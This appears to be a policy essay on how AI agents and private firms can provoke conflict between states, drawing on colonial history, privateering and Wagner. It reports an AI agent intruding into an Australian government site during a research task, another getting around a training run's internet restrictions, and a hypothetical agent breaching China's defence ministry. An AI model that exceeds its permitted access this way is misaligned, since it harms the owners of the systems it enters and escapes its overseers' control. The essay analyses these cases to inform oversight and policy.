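Suppose an American developer asks its agent to research military budgets, and the agent breaks into a server at China's defence ministry while the two countries' navies are confronting each other near Taiwan. Like OpenAI's agent, it reads some files, obtains a list of others and creates a small test file. Everyone then takes as long to respond as they did in 2026.

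| Day | Australia | The imagined crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent enters the Medicare site | The agent enters the ministry's server |
| 54 | OpenAI has documented the intrusion | The developer learns what its agent did |
| 83 | OpenAI emails a public mailbox | The developer writes to the ministry |
| 92 | The prime minister's office hears | China's leaders hear, if their officials are no faster |

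The developer took longer to learn that it had anything to report than either of two past crises between states lasted. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and in 1914 Britain entered the war 37 days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

China might not notice an intrusion. Services Australia's 24-hour security centre missed the one into its own systems. A defence ministry would presumably look harder, particularly during a confrontation at sea, but it would also be dealing with many real attempts to break in. If it missed the agent, the agent could not affect the crisis until the developer admitted the intrusion.

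If China did notice, its investigators would probably suspect American intelligence. They might trace the connection to a commercial server in the United States, but spies rent those too. Investigators usually start with the enemies they know. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that Australia's cyber agency in October named hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, and mentioned the "unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" as a new threat.

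The test file was trivial on a health statistics website, but on a military server it would be the most alarming trace, because someone who can create a file there may also be able to damage the server. Officers who already feared an attack could take the file for a rehearsal, and an agent's search for budget figures would then look like preparation to shut down the ministry's network.

Beijing would then demand an explanation. The American president would ask his intelligence agencies and military commanders, who would truthfully say they had not done it. If he announced that no American was responsible, he would be wrong without knowing it. When the developer came forward weeks later, the president's statement would look like a lie to Chinese officials, just when he needed them to believe that an AI agent had acted by itself. He would do better to say only that no US agency was responsible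 and that he was asking the companies.

China could get an answer much sooner by asking American developers about an attack. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion because nobody had complained and it did not know what to look for. It took only four days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. If China supplied the time of the attack and the address of the server involved, American developers could search their records for a match, perhaps within days. But this would show a rival what China's defences could detect, which few generals would want to do during a crisis.

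If the developer finds the match, it can show Beijing its records, including the instruction to research budgets and each command the agent sent. Chinese investigators can compare the times with their own server's records, which a forger could not easily reproduce without having seen them. If the times agree, that would be good evidence that this agent entered the server. It would not rule out an official request for the intrusion, because such a request need not appear in the company's records. Evidence that the agent had also broken into a dozen civilian sites in neutral countries would help, because no military purpose would explain those break-ins.

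The developer may not be free to share any of this. An American company that found a hole in the Chinese defence ministry's security would probably consult its government before writing to Beijing. Some officials might want the hole reported quickly, while others might want to use it to spy on the ministry during the crisis. If an American intelligence agency used the agent's way in, the United States would have turned a company's accident into its own operation, and its original denial would no longer be much use.

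The most dangerous mistake would probably happen before any of these explanations. Suppose China's commanders fear that their network is about to fail, so they disperse missiles and send ships to sea. American satellites detect the movements, and American commanders, who don't know the reason for them, raise their own readiness. Each side now has evidence of the other's preparations, independent of the intrusion. A developer's confession on day 54 would explain how the crisis began, but it might not persuade either side to stand down.

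Several things would restrain Chinese officials. They would be used to foreign spying. A server with budget figures is also likely to be separate from the systems that command missiles, and the ministry's staff would know this. Leaders considering war would look for other signs of an attack, such as troops boarding ships, and would want time to be sure. China also has its own AI developers, whose agents might one day enter an American system, so it has some interest in both countries treating accidental intrusions as accidents.

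An intrusion like the Australian one would therefore be very unlikely to trigger a war by itself. It could more plausibly make an existing crisis worse, by ending talks or convincing one side that the other was lying. The risk would be greater if the agent had damaged something. If it had disabled a military network while ships were at sea, for example, the network would still be down after an apology.

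### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. According to Axios, the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue, which the Americans called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments were due to hold another exchange by November.

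Such a channel would help in the imagined crisis because Chinese officials could ask about the intrusion privately, and Americans could reply without making a public promise they might regret. Both sides could also exchange technical details before their commanders drew conclusions.

But a line between governments does not by itself oblige either one to use it, and there is no publicly known duty to report a particular incident by a deadline. Officials also cannot use the line to share information that neither government has. For the first 54 days in the example, the American official could say only that he was checking.

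### The White House accord

Four days later, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

An auditor who examined how a company tests its agents might spot a missing alarm, and a board committee might insist on one. These precautions would be useful, but they would not commit the company to telling a foreign government that an agent had entered that government's computers. A company could keep every commitment in the accord, as reported, and still take three months to send a notice, then email it to the wrong mailbox.

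### What a duty to notify would change

CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify Australia. Both said they would welcome a rule requiring them to do so. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would already tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

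A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could remove most of the 29 days that OpenAI spent preparing its account, but it would not shorten the 54 days before discovery. An Australian law would require companies to inform the Australian government, whereas in the imagined crisis the American president needs the information first. The developer would therefore have to report quickly both to the victim and to an office in its own government that could reach the president at night.

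The longer delay depends on how well developers watch their own agents. OpenAI says it has blocked live internet access in the kind of environment where the June test ran and now gives its agents stored copies of web pages. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff for an urgent review. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and the new controls have not been perfect. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident by 25 September. Five days would still be a long wait for two navies in a confrontation, but an American president could tell Beijing within a week which company's agent was involved.

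## How often private acts lead to conflict, and what decides the outcome

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often private acts lead to conflict, because people mostly write about the ones that caused trouble. Some failures of control also go unrecorded. Australia might never have learned of the intrusion by OpenAI's agent if the company had not searched its own records. Estimating the frequency requires a list of every case that meets a fixed definition, including those that caused no conflict.

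No such list of firms and wars is known. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Nicholas Anderson studied a related question by listing the foreign territory that great powers took between 1816 and 2014 and trying to establish who had ordered each acquisition.

### Territory taken without orders

Anderson counted only cases in which a great power used coercion to take land that had inhabitants or another claimant, intended to keep it, and succeeded. This excludes purchases such as Alaska. There were 258 such cases, and Anderson could establish who had ordered 251 of them. In 55 of those 251, or 22 percent, nobody in the capital had given permission.

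He treated a case as authorized if the head of government, the foreign, defence or colonial minister or, in wartime, the military high command had approved it in advance. He normally wanted one primary source or at least two secondary ones before calling a case unauthorized. Meeting this standard was difficult because historians often write that "Russia" took a province without saying which Russian decided to. Ministers who had lost control of their agents also had reason to hide it, so he suspects the true share of unauthorized cases is higher.

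Anderson then tested two explanations. The first was poor communication. Where the territory had a telegraph station when the great power took it, 10 of 131 acquisitions (8 percent) were unauthorized. Where it had none, 45 of 120 (38 percent) were. The second was the danger of a clash with another strong state. He called an acquisition risky if, for example, the land belonged to another great power or its ally, lay on its border, or belonged to a regional power such as Mexico. Only 9 percent of the risky acquisitions were unauthorized, compared with 32 percent of the others. (The chapter mentions eleven risky unauthorized cases, but its notes list ten, which fits the percentages better.)

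Telegraph lines became more common over time and generally reached nearby places first, so the first result might only reflect the date or the distance. To check this, Anderson estimated an equation that in simplified form is

U = a + bT + cR + controls + ε

U is 1 if an acquisition was unauthorized and 0 if it was authorized. T is 1 if the territory had a telegraph station, and R is 1 if taking it was risky. The controls include the year, the distance from the capital, whether there was a wider war, and the great power's strength and form of government. ε is what the other terms do not explain. His estimate of b was −0.234, with a standard error of 0.074, so an acquisition was about 23 percentage points less likely to be unauthorized if the territory had a telegraph station. His estimate of c was −0.140, with a standard error of 0.055, so a risky acquisition was 14 points less likely to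 be unauthorized. The risk result is less secure, because it loses statistical significance when he controls for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 cases took place.

Democracies were about as likely as autocracies to gain territory through unauthorized acts by their agents, and states with good records of their own population and land did no better than others. Agents sometimes disobeyed even when their government could reach them. Six of the ten unauthorized acquisitions with a telegraph station were seizures of German colonies during the First World War. Another was Manchuria, where the Japanese army acted independently even though the government in Tokyo could easily contact it.

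### What the figures leave out

Anderson had to exclude failed attempts, because a governor who quietly gives back a village leaves little trace in the archives. His figures therefore cannot show whether the risk result arose because agents were afraid to seize risky territory or because they seized it and had to return it.

The figures also count territorial acquisitions rather than wars. Anderson found that 38 percent of the unauthorized acquisitions were part of a wider war or followed directly from one, compared with 56 percent of the authorized ones. These percentages don't measure how many of those wars began because of an unauthorized act.

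The last unauthorized case on the list is Manchuria, which Japan's army invaded in 1931 and finished taking in early 1932. The lack of later cases is weak evidence that modern communications have ended unauthorized acquisitions, because great powers have made only four acquisitions since 1945 that meet the definition: Tibet, the Dachen Islands, the Paracel Islands and Crimea. If each still had a 22 percent chance of being unauthorized, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing none among the four.

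### How many began with a company or a trader

Most of the agents were officers or officials. Anderson's table gives the date and the territory but not who took the territory, so counting the private cases requires a rule. A strict one would include a case only if a private company, a private society or a trader acting on his own account took the territory first.

Anderson identifies three such cases in his text. The trader Adolph Lüderitz took South-West Africa, Cecil Rhodes's company took Rhodesia, and a private colonial society under Carl Peters took part of East Africa. Two others very probably qualify. The Denhardt brothers, two German adventurers, acquired Wituland on the East African coast, and a British chartered company was already governing North Borneo when Britain made it a protectorate in 1888. Together, these five cases make up 9 percent of the 55 and about 2 percent of all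 the acquisitions whose origin he could establish.

A looser rule would add at least six early conquests in and around India, because the East India Company still formally governed British territory there. That would raise the total to eleven, a fifth of the unauthorized cases. But ministers in London had supervised the Company's political decisions since 1784, and by the time of these conquests its governors behaved much more like officials than merchants. The strict count is therefore closer to what people mean when they ask about an AI firm. The codebook published with *Inadvertent Expansion* briefly describes every case, so a researcher could check both counts.

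### One adventurer, two answers

Within five years, the German government accepted some of Peters's land claims and gave up others. Peters later said he had received "confidential hints" of official support for his first expedition, but Anderson thinks he read too much into a retired official's vague remarks. Bismarck, the German chancellor, accepted the land anyway in 1885. He asked few questions and decided quickly, since no other great power seemed likely to fight over it. Peters then made further claims in what are now Kenya and Uganda. Kaiser Wilhelm II gave these up in 1890, despite public enthusiasm, to avoid a quarrel with Britain.

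Anderson compares five pairs of unauthorized acquisitions, each with one that a government accepted and one that a government refused. Four pairs each involve a single country, and the fifth compares Japan, which kept Manchuria, with Italy, which refused Fiume. Fear of a strong opponent was the main reason for refusing. The poet Gabriele D'Annunzio seized the port of Fiume for Italy in 1919 with help from much of the army, but Rome rejected it because it feared the reaction of France, Britain and above all the United States. Governments do take such risks for conquests they have planned themselves, but they are less willing to when someone else acts first, because they can't choose the moment or prepare for the consequences.

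Agents understood this and tried to make refusal harder. Rhodes recruited young men from influential families for his 1890 expedition so that the British government would feel obliged to rescue them if it went wrong. Governments also misjudged the danger. In 1883 French leaders accepted a naval officer's conquest of Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, because they thought China would stay out, and war with China followed. The French government could have refused the conquest, as it had refused a similar one ten years earlier.

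These comparisons can't be used to estimate how often private acts lead to conflict, because Anderson chose the pairs to show how the decision works. They do suggest that an unauthorized act becomes much more dangerous once the home government decides to keep the gains.

### Unauthorized attacks since 1945

Smaller states still have this problem, though the evidence again concerns soldiers rather than private actors. According to research by Dan Altman and Melissa Lee that Anderson cites, soldiers may have acted without orders from their civilian leaders in about one in five attempted conquests since 1950. In January 1995, Ecuadorian troops acting without their president's permission set up a position in a valley that Peru also claimed, which helped start a short war between the two countries.

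The most important recent conflict that may have begun with a private act is the war in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. On 12 April 2014 Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, crossed the border with 52 lightly armed volunteers. They joined local militias and took government buildings in the city of Slovyansk. The historian Mark Galeotti and the journalist Anna Arutunyan think he was defying Moscow's wishes. The Russian government seemed reluctant to get involved at first, having just taken Crimea at little cost. But in August it sent about 6,500 troops. Arutunyan thinks President Vladimir Putin feared looking weak if he backed away.

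If this account is right, private volunteers triggered an armed conflict between two states. But it may be wrong, since Girkin would want people to believe his boast that he had "pulled the trigger", and the Russian government had reason to let him take the credit. It had only recently denied that the unmarked soldiers in Crimea were Russian. Girkin had earlier worked in security for a Russian investor, Konstantin Malofeev, but no firm is known to have ordered him across the border.

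### Why states gave up privateers

*Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (Thomson 1994) explains how European rulers encouraged private violence for centuries and then suppressed it. A ruler who licensed private captains or trading companies got a fighting force without paying for it. He took a share if they succeeded, and could say that the affair was private if they offended another ruler. In 1622, for example, the East India Company helped Persia capture Hormuz from the Portuguese while England was at peace with Spain, whose king also ruled Portugal. James I had to deal with the Spanish complaints and made the Company pay him £10,000.

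But licensed fighters had their own interests. Captains who had raided enemy ships in wartime often became pirates when peace came, and trading companies fought each other while their governments were allies. Thomson argues that rulers came to see that they could not keep profiting from private violence while denying responsibility for it. In her account, a state that claimed sole authority over its territory had to answer to other states for violence that came from there. Laws such as the American Neutrality Act of 1794 put this idea into practice.

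Privateering, the licensing of private captains, ended largely through a bargain. In the Declaration of Paris of 1856, Britain, France, Russia and four other states agreed to abolish it and to make enemy goods on neutral ships normally safe from capture. Britain had the largest merchant fleet, so it had the most to lose from privateers, while neutral traders wanted the protection for their cargoes. The United States refused to sign because it had a small navy and would have needed private ships in a war against a large one. It was therefore still free in 1863 to threaten Britain with privateers over the Laird rams.

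Thomson's explanation fits the neutrality laws better than it fits the Declaration, which owed much to commercial interests. But in both cases, governments restricted private violence when it threatened something they valued, and a government that relied on private fighters resisted restrictions longer.

### Private military companies in civil wars

Private military companies returned in large numbers after the Cold War, mostly to train, guard or fight for weak governments. They might lengthen a war, since a company paid by the month loses its income when the war ends, or shorten it by helping their client win.

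Research on private military companies has produced mixed results. Ulrich Petersohn (2017) studied weak states between 1990 and 2007 and found that hiring these companies tended to go with more severe fighting. Seden Akcinaroglu and Elizabeth Radziszewski (2013) studied civil wars in Africa and found that the larger wars tended to end sooner when several companies competed for the government's business. Both findings could be true, since a more effective army may kill more people and end the war sooner. The companies' effect is also hard to separate from the reason for hiring them, because a government is more likely to hire foreign fighters when a war is already going badly. Neither study measures whether a company draws its home state into a war with another state.

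### Khasham, February 2018

The Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, came closer than most firms to doing that. On the night of 7 February 2018, several hundred fighters on the Syrian government's side, including Wagner men, attacked an American outpost beside a gas plant near Khasham, in eastern Syria. Anderson puts the American force at about forty special forces troops. The motive may have been commercial, because Syria had reportedly promised a company linked to Wagner's owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, a quarter of the output from oil and gas fields that it recaptured.

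American officers had seen the attackers gathering. They called the Russian military on a line that the two sides used to avoid accidents, and the Russians said the force was not theirs (Thomas Gibbons-Neff, 2018, *How a 4-Hour Battle Between Russian Mercenaries and U.S. Commandos Unfolded in Syria*). Jim Mattis, the American defense secretary, later told senators that he had then ordered the force destroyed. American aircraft and artillery fired on the attackers for hours, and no American died.

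Estimates of Russian casualties run from a few dozen to a few hundred. *The Truth about the Russian Deaths in Syria* (Christoph Reuter, 2018) gives a lower figure of 10 to 20 dead and cites Syrian sources who said that these Russians were stationed nearby and had not joined the attack. If these sources were right, Moscow would have had a stronger grievance, because the Americans killed Russians who were not attacking them.

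It is unclear how much Moscow knew. The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had intercepted Prigozhin telling a Syrian official that a Russian minister had given permission for an operation. Prigozhin might have been exaggerating to impress the Syrians, and the permission may not have covered an attack on Americans. Anderson concludes only that the Russian government may have known of the attack or even authorized it.

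The Russian government publicly disowned the men. It first said that no Russian soldiers had taken part. A week after the battle, the foreign ministry said that perhaps five Russian citizens had died. Some days later it said that several dozen had been killed or wounded, and that they had gone to Syria of their own accord. Russian law bans mercenary work, which made it easier for the government to treat the men as private individuals.

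Both governments had reasons not to take the matter further. The United States had won without losing anyone, and if it had accused Russia of ordering the attack, it would have faced questions about how it planned to respond. If Russia had claimed the men as its own, it would have had to explain why its officers disowned them before the bombing, and nationalists at home would have demanded revenge. American officers could bomb the attackers without believing Russia's denial, as long as Russia stood by it, which it did even as its own citizens were killed. The outcome might have been different if Wagner had killed twenty Americans, because Congress would then have wanted to know which Russian minister gave permission.

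In June 2023 Prigozhin led Wagner in a brief mutiny against Russia's military leaders, and Putin said afterwards that the state had fully financed the group.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the firm controlled | What its state knew | Adopted or disowned | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East India Company, 1686–90 | Ships, soldiers and forts | The king approved the war orders | Approved beforehand | War with the Mughals, which the Company lost |
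| Jameson Raid, 1895–96 | About 600 armed men | A minister knew the plan, probably not the date | Disowned during the raid | British–German quarrel; the Transvaal armed |
| *Alabama*, 1862 | A shipyard | Repeated American warnings | Tried to stop her too late | Ten-year dispute and compensation |
| Laird rams, 1863 | The same shipyard | The same kind of warnings | Stopped the ships | War threat ended |
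| Mulliner, 1909 | News of a German factory | The navy already had similar reports | Largely ignored him | Little effect of his own |
| United Fruit, 1954 | Land and lobbyists | Everything, since it ran the coup | The state's own operation | Government overthrown |
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Coverage for sea drones | Unclear | Neither | Ukrainian attack failed |
| Starshield speed limit, 2026 | Drone connections | At least tolerated it | Officials denied ordering it | Lost drones; Kyiv suspected Washington |
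| MizarVision, 2026 | Labelled pictures of bases | Tolerated the posts | Denied involvement | American sanctions |
| Anthropic's two limits, 2026 | Permitted uses of Claude | The company told it openly | Punished the company | No visible effect on the war |
| Amazon in the Gulf, 2026 | Data centres | Knew of the company's military work | Does not apply | Iran attacked the buildings |
| OpenAI's agent in Australia, 2026 | The agent and its records | Apparently nothing | Did not adopt it | Apology and plans for new laws |
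| Wagner at Khasham, 2018 | Armed men | Disputed | Disowned before and after | Many dead, no escalation between states |

The share of rows that ended badly means little, because these cases attracted attention for different reasons. But some comparisons are still useful.

Disputes were easier to contain when the injured government could act against the firm itself, as Aurangzeb and Australia could. Kruger could not do this to Rhodes's company, and the United States could not do it to a shipyard on the Mersey, so both had to deal with the British government. MizarVision is an exception, because American sanctions barely hurt the firm and the dispute still stayed small. A strong wish for peace on both sides can therefore make up for a lack of leverage over the firm.

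A government's actions also mattered more than its statements. Britain condemned the Jameson Raid within days, but Jameson served only a short prison term and the company kept its charter. Britain seized the Laird rams before they could do any harm, and that part of the dispute ended. Russia's denial at Khasham worked, although it was probably misleading, because it let the Americans defend themselves without attacking anyone Russia claimed as its own.

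### What AI changes

A company can now reach its staff anywhere in minutes, but it may not know what its AI agents are doing. OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion after 54 days, about as long as a letter from Burma took to reach London in 1852. Distance slowed the letter, whereas OpenAI already had the records on its own computers and nobody had read them. Colonial officers wrote their own reports, but software can record an agent's commands automatically. A company could therefore supervise its agents much better than any governor or trader was supervised, if it assigns enough people or other software to check the records.

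A call between governments would usually come too late to stop an AI agent. American officers at Khasham saw vehicles gathering and had time to call the Russians before the fighting. But an AI agent can enter a network and finish its work within an hour, as the one in Australia did, and satellites may have nothing to detect beforehand.

It is also harder to tell who is behind a computer intrusion. The Boers captured Jameson's column and knew who had sent it, and American officials could read MizarVision's name on its posts, but an intrusion does not identify who was responsible. As in the imagined intrusion in China, even the developer's records cannot rule out that officials secretly requested it.

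Disowning an AI agent should be easier than disowning a popular adventurer. Crowds are unlikely to cheer a program as London cheered Jameson, and the government would have no well-connected young men to rescue. The developer can shut the agent down, and its government can fine the company. Still, a spy agency might secretly use a route into a rival's network that an agent had found. It would be accepting a fait accompli, much as Bismarck did in East Africa, and if the rival found out, it would have good reason to doubt later denials too.

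The firm's home government is also less likely to punish a company that it needs. The Pentagon needed months to move its classified work off Claude, even though other developers were eager to replace it. If another state asked a government to punish its only supplier of some military system, that government would have to weigh the complaint against losing the system. The United States faced a similar choice in 1856, when it kept the right to license privateers because its navy was too small.
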